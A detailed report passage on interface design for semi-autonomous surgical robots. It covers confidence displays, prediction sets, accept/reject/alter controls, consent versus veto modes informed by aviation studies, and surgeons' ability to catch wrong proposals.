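Prediction sets have been tested less, and mainly with members of the public. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which 450 people identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. On each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the software's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set, which was longer when the software was less certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain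 the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

People given prediction sets were more accurate than people given fixed lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for the fixed lists. The differences were statistically significant and of medium size, but the sets didn't consistently save time. Most of the advantage came from cases where the set contained only one answer. That is encouraging if the software is right when its confidence is high, but a one-item set looks the same as a single proposal, so it doesn't protect against high-confidence errors.

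In that trial, the software alone was also more accurate than people who had its help on two of the three tasks. With the photographs, it tended to lower people's accuracy for the kinds of object it recognized poorly. Surgeons know far more about surgery than these volunteers knew about their tasks, so the result may not apply in an operating room.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) shows when prediction sets help people and when they hinder them. About 600 volunteers each labelled 16 photographs from 1,000 possible labels. They worked without AI advice or saw the top answer with its score, the top ten answers with scores, or a prediction set sorted by confidence but without scores.

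| Help shown | Correct overall | Hard photographs, shorter sets | Hard photographs, longer sets, distorted | Hard photographs, shorter sets, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | – | 52.2% | 23.6% |
| Top answer | 63% | 55.6% | 40.9% | 16.9% |
| Top ten | 64% | 64.5% | 30.1% | 36.3% |
| Prediction set | 66% | 74.2% | 51.1% | 45.1% |

Overall, the three kinds of help performed similarly. On hard photographs without distortion, sets did best when they were short, averaging eight labels, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy fell to 52.8%. The researchers suspect that people tire of searching a long list.

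The last column is the most relevant to a robot in unfamiliar anatomy. The researchers had blurred these photographs or covered them with artificial snow or frost, and the software's top answer was wrong every time. People who saw that answer did worse than people who had no help. The sets still contained the right label for nine of the ten photographs, but they averaged 30 labels, and with the longest sets people did no better than on their own.

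A list can also narrow a person's search. In the same experiment, 60% of participants who saw a single answer reported using the catalogue of labels to look for a better one, compared with 23% and 28% in the groups that saw lists. A surgeon with two plausible proposals on the screen may likewise forget to consider a third. A permanent option such as "none of these" would at least remind the surgeon to consider others.

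Neither trial tested a prediction set with a score beside each item, although a surgical display could easily show both. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. On a surgeon's screen, each unlikely step takes time to dismiss.

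### Numbers, bands, colours and words

The 2025 patent application lists three ways to show confidence: a number, a colour gradient over the picture, or an alert when the score crosses a threshold. A surgeon can check a number against a rule, such as never accepting a clip with a score below 0.9. But the number misleads a surgeon who reads it as the probability that the step is safe.

Bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" are quicker to read than numbers, but their boundaries can exaggerate some differences and hide others. If "medium" runs from 0.50 to 0.95, proposals at 0.55 and 0.94 look the same, while one at 0.49 looks much worse than one at 0.51. Words such as "probably" have no fixed boundaries, so two surgeons may understand them differently. These words are still useful in spoken announcements, which let the surgeon keep looking at the tissue.

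Unlike a single number, colour can show where the software's output is uncertain. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* (2026) applied this idea to software that outlines organs for radiotherapy. Its maps showed that uncertainty was concentrated at the edges of organs and in places where the software had marked something that wasn't there. A surgeon could use such a map to decide which part of a proposed cut to inspect. However, colour can hide the tissue underneath, and a surgeon may take green as permission to proceed.

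A review of software for recognizing anatomy in gallbladder removal, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), advises designers to avoid "green-light language" that seems to authorize cutting. It also recommends that displays distinguish structures visible on camera from those the software has inferred. If a duct disappears under fat, for example, the display could draw the visible part as a solid line and the rest as a dotted line.

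Confidence can also change during a step. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing such changes helps. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw its confidence continually updated. The display showed both the current level and its recent history, according to slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association.

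Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. If their first response to the ice didn't work, they were also more likely to reverse it. Because the experiment had only two groups, it can't separate the effect of the current score from the effect of its history.

On a surgical robot, such a display might show the score for clipping fall from 0.90 to 0.60 as dissection uncovers a second tube. Software can already produce the data for this. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston used software that recognized the steps of a stomach-reducing operation in video with 85.6% accuracy, and charted the probability of each step over the course of an operation. But part of the pilots' advantage came from correcting a poor first response, and a surgeon can't undo a cut, so the display has to show a drop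 in confidence before the robot clips or cuts.

### A drawn path or a named step

From a named step, such as "clip the duct", the surgeon can learn what the robot plans to do but not which tube it has identified as the duct. If the robot has mistaken the common bile duct for the gallbladder's duct, the surgeon sees the same words as in a correct proposal.

A path drawn on the live picture, with a mark where the clip will close, lets the surgeon see if the clip would go on the wrong tube or a few millimetres too close to the liver. A drawing is less useful for explaining the purpose of a movement or what comes next, so a designer may want to show the step's name as well. The drawing also has to follow the tissue. If the duct moves while the mark stays still, the surgeon may approve a position that no longer matches the plan.

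Thin lines also suggest more certainty than the software may have. A single arrow would hide a range of directions as wide as the one in the pituitary surgery study by Sangalli and colleagues, but a wedge showing the full range would cover much of the picture. When the range is that wide, the robot probably shouldn't propose a path.

### Attention at the console

The surgeon at a console watches the operation through a viewer, so graphics there compete with the tissue for attention. People concentrating on one thing can fail to notice another in plain view, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. What they are looking for affects what they miss. In laboratory tests, people following black shapes on a screen noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one. A surgeon checking whether a highlighted clip position is correct might similarly miss bleeding at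 the edge of the picture.

*Step-based system for providing surgical intraoperative cues* (2019), a patent application from the health technology company Verily, argues for limiting what appears on the screen because extra information easily distracts surgeons, showing everything at once crowds the display, and overlays can cause inattentional blindness and impair judgment. The software it describes recognizes the current step from the camera images and shows material for that step or the next one, such as a diagram of the anatomy, a scan from before the operation, or the camera picture with annotations.

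The inventors' concern is reasonable, although much of the medical research on inattentional blindness, including work on augmented-reality aids, doesn't rule out other causes for the misses. Their solution also depends on the software recognizing the step correctly. If it still labels the step as dissection when the clip applier is already around the duct, the cue for clipping will come too late.

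Prosecution Insights (2026), a website that tracks US patent applications, lists a later application from the same family, now held by Procept BioRobotics. In its first, non-final decision, the patent office rejected all 20 claims, most of them because an earlier application already described recognizing the stage of an operation and showing relevant images or advice. The family does include a granted patent, number 12,102,397. Another patent document, *Method for Intraoperative Display for Surgical Systems*, gives each piece of data a priority value, which is used to allocate space on the live video.

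A designer who wants less on the screen could show the software's confidence score only when it is low. The surgeon then has less to read during routine steps, but may take a missing score as a sign of safety, as with a warning beep that doesn't sound. Showing the score all the time avoids this problem, though people may stop reading a number that is nearly always 0.97.

It may be better to base the choice on the surgeon's behaviour as well as the score. The NDIA slides cite an experiment by Okamura and Yamada (2020), in which every type of cue tested brought people's trust closer to a system's real reliability than no cue did. The slides recommend presenting such cues only when trust clearly needs correcting. A robot could apply this by prompting the surgeon when they accept a 0.55 proposal within half a second. Nobody appears to have tested this in surgery, and a surgeon may accept quickly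 because they had already planned the same step.

The timing of a cue also matters. The gallbladder review suggests that a prompt at a decision point may be easier to interpret than continuous colouring, but warns that an alert is useless once a dangerous movement has begun. It also favours letting surgeons hide an overlay, ask for a clean view and record their disagreement. The controls for stopping a robot that proposes steps should remain available when the surgeon hides the graphics.

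### Do precise figures lend false authority?

Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, warn that a probability with two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. They see a particular danger in surgery, where time is short, and fear that surgeons who repeatedly accept recommendations will come to confirm them passively instead of actively reasoning through them.

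A short calculation supports their point about decimals. If engineers check a score of 0.55 against *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / n)

With 100 cases, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 65%. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point, which would justify the second decimal place, would require about 38,000 cases. Few surgical datasets have close to that many cases for any one step.

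Tschandl and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to abandon their own diagnosis when the software gave its top choice a much higher probability than it gave theirs. When the researchers secretly switched the probabilities to favour a wrong answer, the software's help lowered accuracy, even among experts.

The case against hiding uncertainty is that it leaves the surgeon with no cue for when to look more closely. The radiotherapy paper argues that predictions without uncertainty encourage passive acceptance, although it tested the maps and not clinicians' reactions to them. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026), on lung cancer, shows how a doctor could use an ambiguous result. If the prediction set contains both "will respond" and "won't respond", the tests haven't settled the question, and the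 patient needs closer monitoring or more tests. In the gallbladder example, a set with both clipping and dissection could likewise prompt the surgeon to expose the duct further before placing a clip.

The pilot experiment gives this argument some support, because up-to-date confidence improved people's actions as well as their ratings of the aid. Many studies measure only agreement. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025), a system of confidence scores reduced the rate at which clinicians overrode AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. For diagnoses with scores of 90% to 99%, the rate was 1.7%. The researchers present this as a success, but they would need to compare clinicians' decisions with the correct diagnoses to show whether clinicians were also catching fewer errors.

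On balance, the objection that probabilities carry false authority is a better argument against decimals than against showing uncertainty. A display could show "about half" or "45–65%" and name the main alternative. The surgeon would then know that the decision is close, without being shown more precision than the engineers can support.

### What surgeons say they want

Surgeons seem more interested in help with seeing than in advice on what to do. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) showed 53 surgeons from five continents video of robotic operations on the upper digestive tract and asked them to rate five kinds of assistance.

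| Kind of assistance | Average usefulness score |
|---|---|
| Recognizing anatomy | 4.57 |
| Detecting risks | 4.45 |
| Assistance from a vision-language model | 3.94 |
| Guidance on decisions | 3.51 |
| Recognizing the current step | 3.36 |

The two lowest scores went to the functions closest to proposing the next step. This may be because experienced surgeons usually know which step they are on and what comes next. They might feel differently about a robot that carries out the step itself, since they would need to know its plan. The survey didn't cover that situation, and 79.2% of the respondents had never used AI tools during an operation.

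Still, three-quarters of respondents said they would be confident relying on clinically validated tools, and 86.8% agreed that AI assistance could improve surgical performance. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, 90.6% thought that trainees and fellows would benefit, while 69.8% thought consultant surgeons would. Trainees may gain the most from seeing alternatives, but they are less able to recognize a bad one.

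These ratings favour displays that first mark the duct, the artery and the danger zones, then draw the proposed step on that picture. But surgeons may like a display without understanding it. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) asked clinicians to judge different ways of explaining an AI overlay on a single still image from an operation. It cautions that some respondents may have been satisfied with an explanation they had understood only partly or wrongly, and that preferences could change in live surgery, where the view shifts quickly and the surgeon has more to think about.

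## The accept, reject and alter controls

When the screen shows a proposal, the surgeon has to answer it by pressing a pedal. The software needs rules for what each answer means, how long it stays valid, and what the robot does if no answer comes. Researchers have tried parts of this exchange on artificial models of the body and on pig organs, but the evidence on how well people use such controls comes mostly from airline pilots.

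### From proposal to movement

Engineers usually write such rules as a *state machine*, a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. A proposal needs five states.

| State | How a proposal gets there | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The software chooses a step and displays it | Waits, or in veto mode starts a countdown |
| Accepted | The surgeon accepts, or in veto mode the countdown ends | Checks that the scene is still the same, then starts |
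| Rejected | The surgeon refuses | Stays still, then offers another step or returns control |
| Altered | The surgeon changes the step | Checks the changed step and displays it as a new proposal |
| Expired | The scene changes, or in consent mode the time runs out | Withdraws the proposal and stays still |

In either mode, a proposal has to expire when the scene changes, because it describes the tissue as the camera saw it a moment ago. The software should also tie each answer to one proposal. Otherwise, if the screen changes from "free more tissue" to "clip the duct" just as the surgeon presses the pedal, the surgeon approves the clip by accident. To prevent this, the software can simply ignore any acceptance that arrives within half a second of a change on the screen, while still obeying every rejection.

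The robot shouldn't switch to a different step after the surgeon has accepted one. Learned software can do this because it may keep reconsidering its current task before finishing it. *SurgeCount* (2026) describes a remedy in a robot system that counts surgical sponges. The robot works on one task until it reaches a stop, and a vision-language model chooses the next task only then, following the task sequences that the operators' written protocol permits. The system logs every decision.

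In *Modelling of Surgical Procedures using Statecharts for Semi-Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, Falezza, Piccinelli and colleagues built a state machine for two robot arms that do the assistant's work during prostate removal. After about twenty minutes of instruction, three surgeons used it on a phantom, completing a total of 38 runs of three phases. In one phase, the surgeon says "left arm grasp the catheter", and the arm follows the catheter at a distance of 3.5 cm. Once the surgeon lifts the catheter and holds it still, the arm moves to 1 cm away to signal that it is about to take hold. It then turns and opens its gripper, moves in, and closes it. The surgeon can say "retry" to restart the grasp, or "pull more" and "pull less" to adjust it.

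In this design, the software treats the surgeon bringing the catheter to rest as the signal to go ahead. The surgeon doesn't have to give a separate command, but pausing for another reason sends the same signal.

In the paper's description of the right arm, "stop" has the same trigger label as "right arm close the instrument", the command that makes the scissors cut the thread. This is probably a typing error, because the list of symbols gives the two commands different labels. In working software, the same mistake would make the scissors cut the thread when the robot was ordered to stop. Falezza and colleagues point out that engineers can verify mathematically that a state machine follows its design, but this would catch such a mistake only if someone had included "stop never leads to a cut" among the properties to verify.

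### SRT-H, a robot that puts its plan into words

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot, already produces something like a spoken proposal. Its software is split into two models (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *SRT-H*, *Science Robotics*, 2025). The high-level model plans in words, and the low-level model turns those words into arm movements.

According to the *SRT-H* project page (2025), the high-level model generates a task instruction, which states the main goal, and a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also sets a flag, and the low-level model receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise.

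*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the high-level model issues new instructions every three seconds, using the five latest camera frames, and the low-level model generates about two seconds of movement at a time. The high-level model chose the right next task 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time, and chose correctly among 18 kinds of correction 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed after a poor instruction because it got another chance three seconds later. It can use that chance to retry after a gripper misses the gallbladder, but it can't undo a cut to the wrong tube.

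The work covers the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal, not the whole operation. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, list the tasks:

1. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder.
2. It places three clips on the left tube, usually the gallbladder's duct, and cuts the tube. After each clip and after the cut, it returns to a starting position.
3. It does the same on the right tube, usually the artery.

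The steps are one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns. People loaded new clips and exchanged the clip applier for scissors during the tests, but the robot otherwise worked without help on all eight pig gallbladders.

The researchers trained SRT-H on two kinds of human correction. In some demonstrations, the person at the console deliberately put the instruments in a bad position and then showed how to recover. The researchers also fine-tuned the high-level model on corrections given in words. During the tests, the high-level model generated the corrections itself. For instance, when the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, the model output an instruction to take only one.

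The researchers want surgeons to be able to guide such a robot by speaking to it, and designing it to run on written instructions makes this easier to build. But nobody corrected the robot during the eight tests, so the results don't measure how quickly or reliably it would follow a surgeon's corrections.

In an interview with the trade magazine Medical Design Briefs, senior researcher Axel Krieger describes the exchange. The robot announces that it will clip the artery, and the surgeon confirms or tells it to clip the duct first. Krieger says these exchanges happened during training and that the robot no longer needed correction by the time of testing. The magazine calls the robot STAR throughout, but STAR is the older robot that sewed pig intestine. The eight consecutive successes and the two-level software belong to SRT-H.

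The interview also describes the robot as learning from videos of expert surgeons. But according to Hansen and colleagues, the demonstrators were two research assistants without clinical posts, trained by a surgical resident. They recorded both video and the movements of the robot's arms in more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig organs.

People had also done the most delicate work beforehand, dissecting each organ until both tubes were clearly visible. They left out about 10% of the organs because the anatomy was abnormal, for instance where the artery branched or crossed the duct. The robot's instructions refer only to a left and a right tube, so it never had to identify the duct. If the researchers chose the eight test organs in the same way, the tests excluded the kinds of anatomy for which a surgeon is most likely to need the reject button.

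### After a rejection

When the surgeon rejects a step, the robot should first stay still. If it is holding tissue, it should keep its grip, because letting go is also a movement. It can then offer another step or return control to the surgeon, and the better choice depends on why the surgeon rejected the step.

When a surgeon rejects a proposed step, the software should treat the rejection as evidence that it may have misread the scene, and rank the candidates again. Moving to the next step on the original list can go wrong. In the gallbladder example from *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment*, the model ranks suction second, after clipping, because a dry field will help the surgeon place the clips. Further dissection comes third, with the comment that it is probably not needed. A surgeon who rejects clipping because the duct is in doubt needs further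 dissection, but would be offered suction, which rests on the same mistaken reading of the anatomy as clipping.

A single reject button can't show whether the surgeon means "never", "not yet" or "I'll do this one myself". Two buttons would help, one to request another proposal and one to return control of the instruments to the surgeon. The surgeon shouldn't have to explain the refusal while the patient is bleeding, but engineers can use the reason later to retrain the software.

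The software should also block a rejected step until the surgeon lifts the block or the scene has clearly changed, for instance because more of the duct is visible. Otherwise, a robot that refreshed its proposals as often as SRT-H does could propose the same clip again twenty times a minute, and a tired surgeon might eventually accept it.

After the surgeon rejects two suggestions in a row, returning control to the surgeon is probably safer than making a third, because the right step may not be on the robot's list. *T-FIX* (2025) collects criteria that experts use to judge AI explanations. One is that when a gallbladder has dense scarring or distorted anatomy, the surgeon should switch to open surgery or remove only part of the gallbladder instead of cutting blindly. A robot that has learned only to clip, cut and dissect can't propose either option.

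### Three ways to alter a step

Surgeons can alter a proposal in three ways, and each places different demands on the software.

- **Changing a parameter.** The surgeon keeps the step but moves the clip, changes the angle or reduces the depth.
- **Substituting a step.** The surgeon replaces "clip the duct" with "free more tissue".
- **Reordering steps.** The surgeon wants the robot to deal with the artery before the duct.

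Changing a parameter of the proposed step is the easiest alteration to build. In *SutureBot* (2025), a research system for sewing on practice material, the user marks on a screen where the needle should enter and leave. With these targets, the robot placed the needle 59% to 74% more accurately than when given only the task's name. A similar control could let a surgeon drag a proposed clip to a better place. The surgeon can substitute a different step only if the robot has learned it. Reordering steps can affect every step that follows, so the software has to show the surgeon the whole new sequence.

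Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, cites a study of pilots in highly automated cockpits in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding the automation involved reprogramming it rather than flying by hand. Pilots may reprogram more often than they take over, so the figure doesn't prove that each attempt is riskier. But it suggests that designers should test the alter control, which changes the machine's plan, at least as carefully as the stop button.

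Olson describes two crashes in which the automation made a different alteration from the one the crew intended. In January 1992, a crew approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, so the entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. In 1995, a crew approaching Cali in Colombia entered "R" to fly to a point called Rozo. The computer used that letter for a radio beacon near Bogotá, in nearly the opposite direction. The aircraft turned towards the beacon and flew into a mountain.

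On a surgical console, "3" could mean three millimetres or three degrees, and "clip lower" could mean lower on the screen or lower on the duct. If the surgeon drags the mark on the picture, they don't need to specify a unit. If they speak or type the change, the software should draw the result and wait for approval before the robot moves.

### Why an altered step needs a fresh check

A confidence score applies only to the step for which the software calculated it. Suppose a proposed clip scores 0.95 and lies 5 mm from the common bile duct. If the surgeon moves it 4 mm towards the duct, the gap shrinks to 1 mm and the old score no longer applies. If the display still shows 0.95, the software will appear to have approved the new position, which it has not assessed.

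Changes can also have side effects elsewhere in the plan. Olson describes flight computers that delete all altitude limits on the approach when the pilot selects another runway. The designers assumed that a new runway would usually mean a new approach. When pilots only switched to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expected the aircraft to obey the old limits, and pilots often failed to notice that the computer had deleted them. In a gallbladder removal, a surgeon who moves the cut earlier in the sequence might cause the robot to cut a duct with only two of its three clips in place.

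No single checker can cover all of this. Planning software can calculate whether the arm can reach the new position without hitting another instrument. A written protocol can rule out steps in the wrong order, such as cutting before clipping. *SurgeCount* combines such a protocol with a visual check for each skill.

A separate controller can enforce limits on movement, whatever the learned model has planned. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports a test of this arrangement in four living rabbits. A learned model removed the appendix in three of them, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, the operators handed over control with one arm in an awkward position, and the controller that monitors the joints stopped the arm before any movement commanded by the model reached tissue. The controller was also set to abort if the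 instrument's pivot point at the body wall drifted by 5 mm, but the drift never exceeded 0.84 mm. Four animals on a single day are too few to estimate how often such a controller would miss a dangerous movement.

A controller of this kind checks geometry and would allow a smooth movement that clips the wrong duct, so the surgeon has to check the anatomy. The criteria in *T-FIX* are specific enough to serve as a checklist. The lower third of the gallbladder must be free of the liver, only the duct and the artery should be visible entering it, and the surgeon should not divide either until its identity is beyond doubt.

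After these checks, the surgeon should see the altered step again and accept it. For a small change to the camera angle, a second acceptance would be a nuisance, so the robot can make the change straight away.

### Consent and veto in the cockpit

Aviation researchers call consent mode *management by consent* and veto mode *management by exception*. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent mode works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while air traffic control sent instructions. The automation proposed what to do, and the pilots had to give informed consent. The researchers built a conflict into every descent.

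Olson and Sarter (1999) define two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects or carries it out in an unwanted way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst of all when the automation did more than they expected. The researchers attributed this to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

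A surgeon could accept "clip the duct" without realizing that the acceptance also covers the cut. A proposal should therefore list everything the robot will do before it next asks for approval. The list also has to be readable. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

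The evidence on veto mode, or management by exception, is about pilots' preferences. In a survey of 206 airline pilots, a strong majority favoured management by consent, mainly because it kept them in control. They leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high and the task wasn't critical. The first two conditions are a problem for veto mode, since time pressure also made the pilots in the experiment worse at spotting conflicts. A busy surgeon may likewise want fewer questions when an unflagged mistake is most likely to get through.

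Neither the experiment nor the survey measured whether people catch more errors in consent mode or in veto mode. A pilot or surgeon who studies a proposal and still misses the flaw would probably miss it in veto mode too, where they might also look too late. Requiring consent only for the steps that matter would reduce both the delay and the habit of accepting by reflex.

### What 51 seconds buy

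If SRT-H required consent before each of its 17 tasks and each answer took 3 seconds, this would add 51 seconds, or 1.4% of a one-hour operation. The robot was already nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, so a team in a hurry might still resent the delay.

Veto mode saves those 51 seconds only if the countdown runs while the robot is doing something harmless, such as moving an empty clip applier towards the duct. The surgeon needs time to read the announcement and object, and if the robot stands still for 3 seconds before every task, the total is the same.

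The earlier rule for when a question is worth its cost also applies to the choice between the two modes. Let *q* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *m* the extra share of wrong proposals that the surgeon misses in veto mode, and *H* the harm of a wrong step, measured in seconds of delay that would be equally bad. Consent is worthwhile when

q × m × H > seconds that the question adds

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, and the surgeon misses 50% of the wrong ones in veto mode but only 30% in consent mode. Then *m* is 0.2, and a 3-second question is worthwhile if a wrong step is worse than a delay of 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. Clipping and cutting the common bile duct is much worse than that, because it can cause lifelong illness. Handing over the wrong instrument delays the operation by perhaps ten seconds. Even if the robot picked the wrong instrument 5% of the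 time, a question would save an average of 0.1 seconds while adding 3 seconds.

The mode should depend mainly on whether the team can undo the step. The defaults below follow from that reasoning, but no trial has compared them.

| Step | If the robot gets it wrong | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Move the camera | The surgeon moves it back | Veto, or no announcement |
| Hand over an instrument | The team loses some seconds | Veto |
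| Pull tissue aside | The robot can let go, but the tissue may have torn | Veto, with a limit on force |
| Close a clip | The surgeon may be able to remove it, but it may have damaged the duct | Consent |
| Cut a duct | Nobody can undo the cut | Consent just before the blades close |

Surgical robots have gone furthest without constant approval in controlling the camera. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes software that chose the camera view throughout complete soft-tissue operations on living subjects. Compared with a human assistant, the software gave a better view and made the work feel less demanding.

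Other systems let a robot assistant respond to what the surgeon is doing without asking first. Zini, Minelli and colleagues (2022), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Robot-Assisted Surgical Procedures*, combined software that recognizes the surgeon's actions with a controller that decides what the assistant's arm should do, and tested the system on a simplified physical set-up. The human assistant's work ranges from sucking away blood to removing dead tissue, so a robot doing this work would need to ask before some tasks but not others.

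A robotic scrub nurse, which passes instruments to the surgeon, is the clearest case for veto mode. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) cites one example as related work, RoboNurse-VLA, which uses a model that turns images and language into movements. A scrub nurse robot that predicts the next instrument can pick it up early and hold it ready. The surgeon accepts by taking the instrument and rejects by leaving it, so the exchange needs no button. A wrong guess only means a trip back to the tray, unless the instrument is sharp. An arm that holds out a scalpel nobody expects can injure a hand.

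Asking the surgeon only before SRT-H's six clips and two cuts would take a total of 24 seconds. To reduce this delay, the surgeon could answer during the stops the robot already makes before seven of those eight steps, when someone loads a clip or changes the instrument. However, the robot relaxes its pull on the gallbladder at the end of each return, so the surgeon would be looking at tissue that is about to move. The surgeon could decide which tube comes next, but not exactly where the clip will close. Before the surgeon can decide that, the robot has to pull the gallbladder into position, place the open jaws around the tube, and ask again.

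### Pedals, buttons, touch and speech

How quickly and easily a clinician can accept, reject or alter a proposed step can depend on the device. The comparison below is inferred from how a console works, not from a head-to-head trial.

| Device | Why it suits the console | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Foot pedal | The hands and eyes stay on the operation | The surgeon presses the wrong one of several pedals |
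| Button on the hand control | The finger is already there | A squeeze during fine work counts as an answer |
| Touchscreen | The surgeon can point to an exact place | The surgeon has to let go of a control and look away |
| Speech | It needs neither hands nor feet | The software mishears, or picks up talk meant for a colleague |

On the research version of the da Vinci that Hansen and colleagues used, pedals already adjust the camera and disconnect the hand controls so that the surgeon can reposition the hands. The researchers used the remaining pedals to start and stop recordings. An accept pedal in the same row would need a different shape or position.

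A touchscreen or mouse is better for altering a step than for accepting it. *SutureBot* takes the needle's entry and exit points through a graphical interface because pointing is more exact than describing a place in words. A surgeon at a console could do the same by moving a pointer on the picture with the hand controls while they are disconnected from the robot's arms.

Speech recognition errors have different consequences in the two modes. Suppose the software fails to recognize 2% of commands. Over 17 spoken acceptances, there is a 29% chance that the surgeon has to repeat at least one, which takes a few seconds. In veto mode, at the same error rate, the robot misses one spoken "no" in fifty. A worse error in either mode is for the software to register an acceptance that nobody gave, for example because the surgeon says "clip" to the nurse.

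Many commands in Falezza and colleagues' system start with the name of an arm, as in "left arm pull less". The longer phrase identifies the arm and makes ordinary talk less likely to move the robot. But extra words delay a rejection. With a 3-second countdown, a surgeon who needs 1 second to speak and waits half a second for the software has 1.5 seconds to read the proposal and spot the mistake.

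It therefore makes sense to make acceptance deliberate and rejection easy. The surgeon could accept a step by holding a pedal for half a second, and reject it by tapping another pedal, pressing a button or saying "no". Some rejections will be accidental, but if the robot has not yet moved, the only consequence is that it has to ask again.

### Approving a plan before the robot cuts

Surgeons already edit and approve plans for surgical robots on the market, though usually only once, before cutting begins. For a knee replacement with Mako, software models the joint from a CT scan. The surgeon adjusts the size, position and angle of the planned implant, and the software recalculates how much bone each cut will remove. After approving the plan, the surgeon guides the saw while the robot arm keeps it inside the planned boundary.

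AquaBeam, a Procept BioRobotics robot that removes prostate tissue with a water jet, does more of the work itself. On an ultrasound image, the surgeon marks the tissue to remove. The robot then moves the jet through that area while the surgeon watches.

In effect, both devices use consent mode with one very large step. This suits bone particularly well because bone keeps its shape, so a plan that is right before the first cut is still mostly right at the last. The surgeon can also study the plan while no instrument is inside the patient. A gallbladder changes shape every time the grasper pulls on it, so an approved clip position may be out of date within seconds. For soft tissue, the surgeon could still approve the order of the steps and the forbidden areas in advance, but would have to approve the position of each clip and cut when the robot reaches that step.

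## How well surgeons catch a wrong proposal

A robot that asks for consent before a clip or a cut protects the patient only if the surgeon notices when the proposal is wrong. In the experiment closest to this situation, surgeons accepted about three out of five wrong suggestions. The evidence comes from still pictures, recorded operations, and studies of radiologists and other doctors, and none of it from surgeons answering a robot that was about to act on a patient.

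Morais, Godbole and colleagues published an experiment in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026 in which 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, according to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a newsletter for surgeons. Graphics overlaid on the frames suggested where to cut. These overlays were mock-ups rather than real software output, so the researchers could decide which ones would be wrong.

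The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. The gap of only 16 percentage points suggests they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. With 71 judgements, the margin of error on the 60.6% is at least 11 points either way.

If each surgeon had judged an overlay on every frame, there would have been 380 judgements, but the published rates imply far fewer. STITCHES gives the overall accuracy as 65.4%. If that is the share of overlays that surgeons rightly accepted or rejected, there were about 160 correct overlays and 231 judgements in all, or about 12 per surgeon. The newsletter doesn't explain the other 149. Perhaps some frames had no overlay, or the surgeons judged some frames only without help, since the experiment had two phases.

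By the same calculation, a surgeon who accepted every overlay without looking would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons who looked. But looking stopped 28 wrong cuts. Overall accuracy counts a *false rejection*, the refusal of a correct proposal, the same as a wrong cut, which is usually worse in surgery.

### The same rates applied to 100 proposals

Suppose a robot makes 100 proposals, 10 of them wrong, and the surgeon answers them as the surgeons in the experiment did.

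| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct proposals | 69 | 21 | 90 |
| **All** | **75** | **25** | **100** |

Ten percent of the proposals are wrong before the surgeon reviews them, and 8% of the proposals the robot carries out after the review are wrong. The surgeon rejects four wrong proposals, but also 21 good ones.

For other robots and other surgeons, let *N* be the number of proposals, *w* the share that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the surgeon catches, and *f* the share of correct ones that the surgeon refuses:

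wrong proposals that pass = N × w × (1 − c)

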